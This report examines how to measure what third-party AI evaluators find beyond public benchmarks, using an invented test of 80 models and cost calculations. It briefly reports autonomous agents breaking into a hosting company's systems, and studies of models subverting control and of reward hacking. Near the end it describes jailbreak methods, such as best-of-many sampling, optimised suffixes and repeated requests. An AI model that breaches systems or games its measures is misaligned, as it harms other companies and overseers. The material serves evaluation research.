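# Measuring what third-party AI evaluators find beyond public benchmarks

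## Who tests AI models, and why their added value is in question

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before and after release, and other organisations test them too. The cheapest way to test a model is with a public benchmark, a fixed test whose items and scoring procedure anyone can obtain and run. The items may be exam questions, programming tasks or harmful requests that the model should refuse. The tester sends each item to the model and marks the answers by the published procedure, which may involve comparing them with a key, running the code that the model wrote, or having a second model grade the text. The score is usually the share of items that the model passes.

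Testers still have some choices that can shift a result, such as small changes in the wording of a prompt or the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, adds that a scoring method may have biases that the original testers overlooked. Even so, two competent teams that follow the same instructions should get roughly the same score, and neither needs the developer's permission if the model is sold to the public.

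An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests or reviews an AI model it did not develop, whether or not the developer pays it. Such an organisation can easily fall short of being independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call evaluators independent only if they can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They also expect independent evaluators to be able to repeat their tests and keep assessing over time.

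Outside evaluators do several things that a benchmark run does not. They design new tests, sometimes for a single model, and they probe interactively, choosing each question based on the last answer. The developer Anthropic gave a reason for such probing in a paper published in November 2026. It argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, since a model may refuse a request at first, then comply once the user has reframed it several times (reported in Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Evaluators with enough access also read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test, and some examine the developer's internal evidence, including unpublished documents.

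None of these activities is exclusive to outsiders. A benchmark's designers can write long conversations into a fixed test, and Kumari notes that Google DeepMind has its own specialist teams who try to break its models' safeguards. Some outside work also closely resembles a benchmark run. Frontier Model Forum describes a service called replication, in which the assessor repeats the developer's tests, sometimes with identical prompts and scoring. This can expose errors in the original testing, but it will seldom find a problem that the tests did not cover. Whether an outside evaluator adds anything therefore depends on what it did in a given engagement.

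### Kinds of evaluator

Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, estimates in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen third-party evaluators worldwide. They fall roughly into non-profit research groups, commercial firms and government institutes.

Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has perhaps the widest remit. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months for studies of what AI systems can do autonomously, evaluations of the systems that monitor them, risk assessments and investigations of incidents. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has a narrower current task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December 2026, on OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation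 and "reward hacking" (when a model games the measure its developer uses to train or grade it). Transluce staff will read many past transcripts, along with the raw "chain of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

Apollo Research does similar work, though it also offers a monitoring product. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

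The commercial firms differ considerably. Vals AI scores models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance, so its work resembles a benchmark publisher's. Irregular specialises in security and tests what models can do in cyberattacks. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026 through its AI business, Faculty. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Faculty's planned work at Anthropic includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as their developer intends.

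Governments have built their own institutes to test AI models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the United States, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Institutes from several countries have also tested models jointly, but an institute named on a joint report may not have run the tests. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model. Crediting an evaluator with a discovery therefore requires knowing who designed the test, who ran it and who read the output.

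### Producing facts and reviewing evidence

Evaluators can also be divided by the type of work they do, a division that cuts across these kinds and matters more for measurement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit concerned with loss of control over AI, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis". An evaluator that generates facts runs tests to learn something previously unknown. Examples include UK AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek and Apollo Research's tests for scheming. An evaluator that analyses evidence judges whether the facts a developer has assembled support the developer's conclusion.

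The same organisation can test models in one project and review a company's risk report in another. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. It is also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR also runs its own tests, and it has reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. For that review, METR used unredacted internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

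A benchmark is a reasonable baseline for testing a model's behaviour, because the problems it finds can be compared with those the evaluator finds. It is a poor baseline for evidence review, because no benchmark score can show that a risk report draws a conclusion its evidence does not support. Evidence review needs a different baseline, such as what a competent reader could find using only the public documents. A reviewer who objects to a weak inference in the published text adds little on that point, because a careful reader could have spotted it without privileged access. But no outside reader could have raised an objection that rests on something an employee said in an interview.

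In the second case, reviewers often reach a public conclusion from private facts. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean the term as an accusation. Readers learn whether the risk looks acceptable but cannot retrace the reasoning, and anyone who wants to check the finding needs comparable access. The problem may well grow, because Buck also suspects that once risks become serious, third parties will generate only a small part of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. Comparisons with public benchmarks would then cover a shrinking share of what outside evaluators do.

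### The pledges, the accord and the laws

Outside evaluation of the most advanced models has so far depended largely on developers' goodwill. It typically happens when a developer opts in, or commissions and pays for the work (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents of OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the largest developers began to make promises about outside evaluation. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like that of its own employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

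The two companies have since done this to different degrees. In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that will analyse models during training. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist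 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Neither pledge requires evaluators to show that they can detect anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists qualities that evaluators need, including expertise, which covers understanding how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out equity in the company under evaluation. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover scope, security, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators ask for much the same kinds of conditions themselves. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that ties credibility to scientific objectivity, transparency, independence and protection from interference. These conditions are sensible,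 but an evaluator could meet all of them and still miss most of a model's problems.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company commits to working with an external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. It therefore provides for checking how well developers detect problems, but not how well evaluators do.

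State legislatures have gone further than the federal government. The table follows the summary by Kalkar and colleagues, who call such evaluators independent verification organisations.

| Measure | Status | Main provision | What qualifies an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | State designation of evaluators; no duty on developers to use one | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
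| California AB 1405 | Enacted, companion to SB 813 | Register of AI auditors by 2029 | Registration with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Status as a qualified professional |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed, May 2026 | Pilot with up to five evaluators, who apply state risk standards | Selection by the state |
| Ohio HB 628 | Proposed, December 2025 | Voluntary licence | Independence from the industry and sufficiently rigorous methods |
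| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Proposed, July 2026 | Assessment of large frontier developers every six months | Licence through the Department of Commerce |

Of the enacted measures, only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. As summarized here, none of the six measures, enacted or proposed, requires an evaluator to show that it finds real faults, let alone faults that a free test would miss. The California and Ohio measures come closest, because a regulator could read "documented methods" or "sufficiently rigorous methods" as requiring evidence that the methods work. Kalkar and colleagues add that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of any standards or authority for assessing evaluators. The Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so regulators still have some time to require proof that evaluators find such faults.

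Federal AI legislation had advanced little by the end of October. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER AI Act. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, under which evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report any imminent risk of the gravest kinds within 72 hours of completing an assessment. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted in mid-October that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, also calls for independent audits and "qualified" testers, but does not specify how testers would prove they are qualified.

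*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a remedy. It recommends that funders pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Such a body would need a way to tell good evaluators from poor ones.

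An outside evaluator's added value depends on how many real problems it finds that a public benchmark or another cheap test would have missed. One view is that experts find what fixed tests cannot, because they know the subject, adapt to what they see and have access that no benchmark user has. OpenAI takes this view of its new assessors. Their access should help them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The opposing view is that paid evaluation may repackage what a free test already shows. Most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products, as Brundage and colleagues note, and time is often short. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, according to KPBS, although the evaluators' own standard says that at least 20 are often necessary.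 Under such constraints, an evaluator may do little more than run existing tests and report the scores.

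## Deciding what counts as a found problem and what finding it is worth

People pay for evaluations to help them make a decision, and what counts as a problem depends on that decision. A developer about to release a model needs to know about faults serious enough to delay the release. A hospital choosing between two models cares about errors in clinical work and may not mind whether either model can write malware. An engineer who has to repair a model needs to know the cause of a fault, because she can't tell what to change from a list of bad answers. The same report could therefore contain ten problems for the engineer and none for the hospital.

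Anyone comparing an evaluator with a benchmark should write down the decision the results will inform before testing starts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) provides a form for recording the decision-maker, the purpose, the consequence of an error and whether the decision can be reversed. In its worked example, about a company called RobotCorp, the researchers changed the question from whether to deploy a product to whether to keep paying for the development of safety controls. A missed fault has less serious consequences under the second question, because the company has yet to decide whether to deploy.

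### What makes one problem

Suppose an evaluator finds 200 prompts that get a model to disclose customers' home addresses. That counts as 200 failures if the unit is the prompt and one if the unit is the behaviour. If the unit is the root cause, the count depends on how many separate faults produce the disclosures, which perhaps only the developer can find out. Counting prompts favours whoever writes the most variations on a successful attack, and a benchmark of fixed length cannot add any.

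Software testers have long faced this difficulty with fuzzers, programs that feed another program unusual inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) proposes counting two crashing inputs as the same bug if one fix stops both from crashing the program. The researchers ran 57,142 crashing inputs through 812 successive versions of one program and traced all but about a hundred of them to nine fixes. Counting bugs instead of crashes also affected their comparison of two fuzzers. One fuzzer's lead in crashes was too large to plausibly be due to chance, but its lead in bugs was small enough to have been.

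Tracing every failure to a fix is slow, so many testers merge duplicates by a shortcut, such as comparing stack traces, which list the functions running when the program crashed. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) does this and accepts that a defect reached by two routes may count twice. Such double counting could be common, since seven of ten defects in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) left more than one trace. The shortcut can also merge separate bugs. About 16% of the traces in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* matched more than one bug, so a tester who relied on them would have discarded real discoveries.

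A chatbot's bad answer leaves no crash trace, so merging duplicate findings takes judgement. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three AI scribes, products that write up medical consultations, and verified 618 findings. When a model grouped the findings that a single correction would resolve, about 265 distinct errors remained. Grouping them by how similar their descriptions were left between 352 and 529. The paper's main result is the share of notes with at least one verified error, 31.3%, which duplicates cannot inflate.

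The root cause is the natural unit to count when the purpose is repair. Counting behaviours is usually enough for a release decision, because a developer can hold a model back without knowing why it misbehaves. Whichever unit the parties choose, they should apply the same rule for merging findings to the evaluator and the benchmark. They can also report several units side by side, as *MobileCybench* (2026) does in its test of whether AI agents can find security holes in mobile apps. It counts each vulnerability once, however many of the tested configurations reach it, and excludes publicly known ones from its tally of new discoveries.

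Simply counting faults gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each finding from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, then averages the ratings, with severity weighted 40% and the others 20% each. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) This score suits research better than release decisions, because novelty raises it without adding to the harm. For example, a well-known fault rated 10 for severity, 5 for breadth, 1 for novelty and 10 for reproducibility scores 7.2, while a new fault rated 7 for severity and 10 for novelty, with the same other ratings, scores 7.8. It is safer to estimate the loss from each fault, or to compare the two methods separately within each class of severity.

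Totals can also hide gaps in coverage. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement that their system cover every category of threat, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, compared with 47 with the requirement, but they fell into only two of the six categories. The researchers were evaluating their own system, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

A finding that nobody can reproduce is hard to act on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need the model's version, the product or interface the reporter used, and the location. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

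Even with full details, a model may behave differently on the next run. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, had language models search the same code for flaws five times. Of the flaws the models found that Snyk's scanner had also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the models' other reports, only 14% appeared in all five, and about half appeared just once. Some of these other reports may be correct, since the scanner presumably misses flaws too, but a developer would struggle to work through a list that changes with every run.

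A fair comparison between third-party evaluation and benchmarks gives both the same number of attempts, or reports how often each failure occurs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, shows that a prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time has a 98% chance of causing at least one in 392 attempts. Such a failure may well be important, because users of a popular product could trigger it many times a day. But a benchmark user could also have found it by repeating the test.

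### When a benchmark score counts as detection

A low score shows that something is wrong, but not what. A model might fail a third of the items on a safety test because it helps attackers, or because the scoring program doesn't recognise its way of refusing. Whether such a score counts as detection depends on the decision it is used for. If a developer will hold back any model below a fixed threshold, the score is enough to trigger the right action, but an engineer who has to repair the model still needs to find the fault.

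*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) counts a security bug as rediscovered only if the attempt identifies the vulnerable location, the root cause, the trigger that an attacker controls and a plausible impact. A different, plausible bug in the same file does not count. GPT-5.5 met this standard in 5 of 18 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 met it in one.

No benchmark score could pass such a test, and neither could many evaluators' reports. A workable standard for AI behaviour is less strict. It requires a result to identify the harmful behaviour and the circumstances that trigger it, well enough for someone else to reproduce it. A benchmark can meet this standard if the failed items cluster in one category and the answers show the behaviour. Evaluators' reports must meet it too. Otherwise a vague remark about a model's honesty would count as a found problem even though a low honesty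 score does not.

### An invented test of 80 models

In an invented example, a laboratory trains 80 versions of a model, plants one flaw in each of 50 and leaves the other 30 clean. An outside evaluator, who does not know which versions have flaws, examines all 80, and the laboratory also runs a public benchmark on each. Either method detects a planted flaw if its result meets the standard above. Any flaw reported on a clean model is a false alarm.

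The 50 models with a planted flaw come out as follows.

| | Benchmark detects | Benchmark misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator detects | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Evaluator misses | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

The 30 clean models produce these results.

| | Benchmark flags | Benchmark does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Evaluator does not flag | 1 | 23 | 24 |
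| Total | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The evaluator detects 32 of the 50 flaws, or 64%, but this rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* makes this point about medicine, where a test that finds 70% of cases may sound useful until one learns that existing tests also find 70%. Here the benchmark detects 22 flaws, or 44%, so the net difference is 20 percentage points. "Testing whether the evaluator finds more" explains how to judge whether a gap of this size could be luck.

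Added detection counts only the 14 flaws that the evaluator finds and the benchmark misses, which are 28% of all 50 flaws. They are also half of the 28 flaws the benchmark missed, and an evaluator might prefer to advertise that figure, so a report should always state the denominator. Together the two methods detect 18 + 14 + 4 = 36 flaws, a combined detection rate of 72%.

The test includes clean models because a detection rate is easy to inflate. An evaluator could approach 100% by reporting a flaw in every model and making enough guesses about its nature. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) warns that a target for detection alone is usually pointless for medical tests that give a numerical result, because one can always move the threshold until the test meets the target. It recommends setting minimum standards for both detection and false alarms before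 the study begins. In the example, the evaluator finds more flaws than the benchmark but also raises twice as many false alarms, on 6 of the 30 clean models (20%) compared with 3 (10%).

### Replacing the benchmark or adding to it

A buyer can use the evaluator in place of the benchmark or alongside it. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) ask medical researchers to specify which of these roles a new test will have, since the test's value depends on it (*Addressing the need for economic modelling*). A buyer who replaces the benchmark gains the 14 flaws that only the evaluator detects but loses the 4 that only the benchmark detects, a net gain of 20 points in detection. If the buyer keeps the benchmark, nothing is lost and the gain is the full 28 points.

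The two figures can differ much more than this. An evaluator with the same detection rate as the benchmark would be a poor replacement for it, particularly at a higher price, but could be well worth adding if it found different flaws. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes the value of a signal used alone from its value in combination with another.

Adding the evaluator also adds its false alarms. If the buyer acts whenever either method reports a flaw, there will be false alarms on 7 of the 30 clean models (23%), compared with 3 using the benchmark alone. If the buyer acts only when both methods report a flaw, false alarms fall to 2 in 30 (7%), but detection falls to 18 in 50 (36%), which is worse than with the benchmark alone. Xie and colleagues describe the same trade-off in testing for latent tuberculosis. Treating everyone with at least one positive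 result raised the chance of treatment and the cost per person, while requiring two positive results lowered both.

Another option is to run the cheap test first and call in the evaluator only if the result warrants it. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest that regulators start with simple tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or indicate a higher risk. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a model that clearly fails an easy task is unlikely to manage a hard one, but it works badly for hidden misbehaviour, where a good score on an easy test is weak evidence that the model behaves well. In the example, a buyer who sent only the flagged models to the evaluator would miss the 14 flaws that only the evaluator can find.

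### What the evaluator is worth

The most a buyer should pay to add the evaluator is the expected loss it prevents, minus the expected cost of the extra false alarms:

**break-even price = (chance of a flaw × added detection × chance that detection leads to a fix × loss avoided) − (chance of no flaw × extra false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)**

Suppose that 10% of real models have a flaw of this kind, that 80% of detections lead to a fix, and that each fix avoids a loss of $20 million. The expected gain is 10% × 28% × 80% × $20 million = $448,000. The evaluator alone flags 4 of the 30 clean models. If each false alarm costs $200,000 in investigation and delay, the expected cost is 90% × 4/30 × $200,000 = $24,000. The break-even price is therefore $448,000 − $24,000 = $424,000.

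For a buyer who would drop the benchmark, the gain is calculated from the net difference and comes to $320,000. Extra false alarms cost $18,000, because the evaluator flags a net 3 more clean models. The break-even price is therefore $302,000, plus whatever the buyer saves by not running the benchmark. The $122,000 gap between the two prices is what the benchmark is worth once the evaluator is in place, so dropping the benchmark makes sense only if running it costs more than that.

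The loss is usually the least certain figure in the calculation, and the result is almost proportional to it.

| Loss avoided by a fix | Break-even price, adding the evaluator | Break-even price, replacing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | −$1,600 | −$2,000 |
| $5 million | $88,000 | $62,000 |
| $20 million | $424,000 | $302,000 |
| $100 million | $2,216,000 | $1,582,000 |

If a fix avoids a loss of $1 million, the extra false alarms cost slightly more than the detections save. The evaluation is then worth nothing, but its value isn't negative because a buyer can ignore the results. When people cannot agree on the size of the loss, they can calculate how large it must be to justify the evaluator's fee. An evaluator that charges $300,000 pays for itself if a fix avoids a loss of at least about $14.5 million, and people may find it easier to agree on whether the loss is above or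 below that amount.

The value of an evaluation also depends on whose losses are counted. A flaw might cost society $20 million but its developer only $1 million. The developer would have no financial reason to pay for an evaluation worth $424,000 to society as a whole, which is an argument for requiring audits or funding them publicly.

The 10% also affects what share of the evaluator's extra alarms are false. In the test, 14 of the 18 models that only the evaluator flagged had a flaw. But most of the test models were flawed, unlike most real models. Of 100 real models, the evaluator alone would flag about 15, and only about three of those would have the flaw. At $20 million per flaw this is still a good bargain, but developers who find that four out of five extra alarms are false may stop investigating them properly.

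If that happened, a fix would be less likely and the finding would lose most of its value. Lowering the chance of a fix from 80% to 20% cuts the break-even price from $424,000 to $88,000. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show formally that an evaluation has no value if the repairs would be the same whatever it found. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored its work roughly every two weeks from March to August 2026, but the firm made only three changes to the production version that affected the agent's behaviour. Findings can also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks the agent may have drifted by as much as the largest change they saw from a new version, though they call this figure imprecise.

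The price of an evaluation has to include more than the evaluator's fee. Mougan and colleagues also count disruption to the developer's business and access to sensitive parts of the model as burdens. A developer that spends $100,000 of staff time supporting an evaluation should pay the evaluator at most $324,000.

### Benefits that the count leaves out

An evaluator that finds nothing new may still be useful if it confirms the developer's own results. To measure this, one could give evaluators a set of developers' claims, some known to be wrong, and record how many correct claims they uphold and how many wrong ones they reject. Asking buyers about their plans both before and after they read the report would help show whether the confirmation matters to anyone.

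Buyers may also want reassurance, and the example's tables show how much the tests justify. Before any test, the chance that a model has the flaw is 10%. If the benchmark finds no flaw, the chance falls to 6.5%, and if the evaluator finds none either, it falls to 3.9%. A hospital that would accept a risk of 5% could buy the model after both tests but not after the benchmark alone. The second drop depends on the evaluator's detection rate, and a clean report from an evaluator that never finds anything would not lower the risk at all. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to save companies and government agencies from evaluating models themselves, and to give developers evidence they could use in court. The savings are fairly easy to estimate by adding up the cost of the tests that buyers no longer run.

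Some evaluators improve the developer's own tests. Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of methodology can lead to new test scenarios and clearer scoring rules. A developer could measure the improvement by running its old and revised tests on the same set of flawed and clean models. Any additional flaws the revised tests detect would count towards the evaluator's value, for future models as well as the current one. However, if the evaluator publishes its improved test, the test becomes part of the public baseline, and the evaluator will appear to add less the next time someone measures its contribution.

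Deterrence is harder to measure. A developer that expects an evaluator to catch a shortcut may not take it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which concerns contractors hired to fine-tune models, calculates when cheating has a negative expected return. If P is the probability of detection, the penalty must be more than (1 − P)/P times the gain from cheating undetected. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. At the benchmark's 44% it must be more than about 1.3 times, and at the combined 72%, about 0.4 times. The last two thresholds are probably too low, because the planted flaws were not made by someone trying to escape detection. The condition also assumes that somebody enforces the penalty, and *ReplayAudit* did not test whether anyone was deterred.

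A falling number of findings could mean either that developers have become more careful or that the evaluator has become worse. Finding out which is true requires comparison with an unevaluated group. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, but they could not attribute the fall to the evaluation programme because the firm had no unevaluated agent to compare. A regulator could create such a comparison by announcing that evaluators will examine a random selection of upcoming releases, then secretly running the same test on every release, selected or not. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, collecting enough releases for a clear answer would probably take years.

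## Choosing the public benchmark to compare against

In the invented test, the evaluator found 32 flaws, 14 of which the benchmark missed. The 14 depends on the benchmark as much as on the evaluator, because a weaker benchmark would have missed more of the 32. Any report of added detection should therefore name the baseline, its version and how the testers ran it.

### Possible baselines

The most useful baseline is usually what the buyer would do without the evaluator. For a small firm, that may be running one simple benchmark, which costs little and which anyone can rerun to check the result. But this is also the easiest baseline to beat, so an evaluator that picks its own comparison will be tempted to use it.

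Comparing against the best relevant benchmark is a stricter test, but the tester has to choose that benchmark before the test begins. Running ten benchmarks and keeping the one that detects the most planted flaws gives the benchmarks ten chances to do well by luck. Choosing based on how well each benchmark did on earlier models is fairer.

A bundle of several benchmarks covers more kinds of problem and is still fairly cheap, but false alarms add up. If each of five benchmarks flags 10% of clean models, and their errors are unrelated, the bundle flags 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of them. To keep the total near 10%, each benchmark may flag only about 2% of clean models, and a threshold that strict will miss more real flaws.

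Open-source auditing tools come closer to what a human evaluator does. In Petri, for example, one language model questions another and adapts to its answers. This makes such tools a demanding baseline, though their results depend on the setup. *Offscript* (2025), which describes a tool for checking whether models follow custom instructions, notes that the choice of auditing model greatly affects the results. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving Petri's auditor a codebase sometimes reduced how much of the target behaviour it elicited, and giving it transcripts of the target model's past behaviour had no convincing benefit. A tester who uses such a tool should fix the auditing model, its instructions and the permitted length of each audit in advance.

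A regulator deciding whether to require outside audits should compare them with the developer's own tests, because developers will run those anyway. Outsiders can rarely inspect these tests, and a developer that knows about the comparison could run them more carefully than usual. The regulator could at least make the developer hand over its results before the evaluator starts.

One can also give the baseline the same budget as the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even a limited audit of a frontier model costs $300,000 to $600,000. That money would pay for many repeated benchmark runs, an automated auditing tool and staff to read the transcripts. If the evaluator still finds more, its lead isn't just due to spending more. However, staff who could spend the money well are close to being a second evaluator, and few buyers would ever use such a baseline.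 It is probably best to report the equal-budget comparison, which tests whether the evaluator adds anything that money alone would not, alongside a comparison with the buyer's actual alternative to show whether the evaluator is worth hiring.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Someone has to decide how bad a benchmark score must be to raise an alarm. Suppose that in the invented test the benchmark flags any model that fails more than 20% of the items in one category. The table shows what happens if the laboratory changes only this threshold.

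| Failed items needed for an alarm | Flaws the benchmark detects (of 50) | Benchmark's false alarms (of 30) | Flaws only the evaluator detects | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40% | 12 | 1 | 22 (44%) | +40 points |
| More than 20% | 22 | 3 | 14 (28%) | +20 points |
| More than 10% | 28 | 6 | 10 (20%) | +8 points |
| More than 5% | 40 | 15 | 4 (8%) | −16 points |

The evaluator's work is the same in every row. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report either that the evaluator beats the benchmark by 40 points or that it loses by 16.

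With a 10% threshold, the benchmark raises six false alarms, the same number as the evaluator. The evaluator's lead then falls from 20 points to 8, so more than half of the original lead came from setting the benchmark to raise alarms less readily than the evaluator. Matching the number of false alarms is a sensible default when nobody knows how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

A buyer that knows the costs of missed flaws and false alarms can choose the best threshold for itself. At the costs assumed in the previous section, a missed flaw is so much more expensive than a false alarm that a buyer with only the benchmark should pick the 5% threshold. The expected gain from adding the evaluator would then fall from $448,000 to $128,000, before counting the cost of the evaluator's false alarms. These figures assume that engineers would keep investigating alarms properly, but that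 is doubtful when half of all clean models set one off.

The laboratory should set the benchmark's threshold on a separate group of models and give it to a third party before testing starts. The evaluator also needs a threshold for what counts as a finding. Otherwise it could describe its suspicions as "possible concerns" and decide later which of them were findings, while the benchmark results are held to a threshold fixed in advance.

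### The same model, tools and number of attempts

A fair comparison applies the public benchmark and the third-party evaluation to the same version of the model, with the same tools and comparable prompting effort, and looks for the same kinds of problem. Published scores seldom allow this. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. Anthropic used 489 of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It averaged its scores over 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but over five for Opus 4.7.

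The largest score differences come from the scaffold, the software that runs an AI agent and gives it tools. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompts mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a difference that could easily have been chance.

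The company that hosts the model can also affect the score. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, which Epoch AI counted as failures. On a safety test, the same fault could make a model look safer than it is, because a scoring program may count an empty answer as a refusal when the model would have complied. A tester can catch such problems by first reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, checking its setup against the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

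Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests they got the model to comply with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. They consider a comparison sound when the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

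Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of the first condition is a published comparison of two ways of breaking a model's safeguards. One method, with a reported success rate of 89%, tries many settings for how the model selects words. The other, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, reached 31%. But the first method used the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, while the second used a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

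They then tried the simplest possible attack, sending the same plain request 50 times at a high temperature. Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate attacks had reached 88% on this model with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an answer is harmful), so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, repetition alone apparently did almost as well as the best attack, so the evaluator and the benchmark need to use the same number of attempts.

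The second condition often fails because the judge makes mistakes. The measured rate depends on them as follows:

**measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge counts as successes)**

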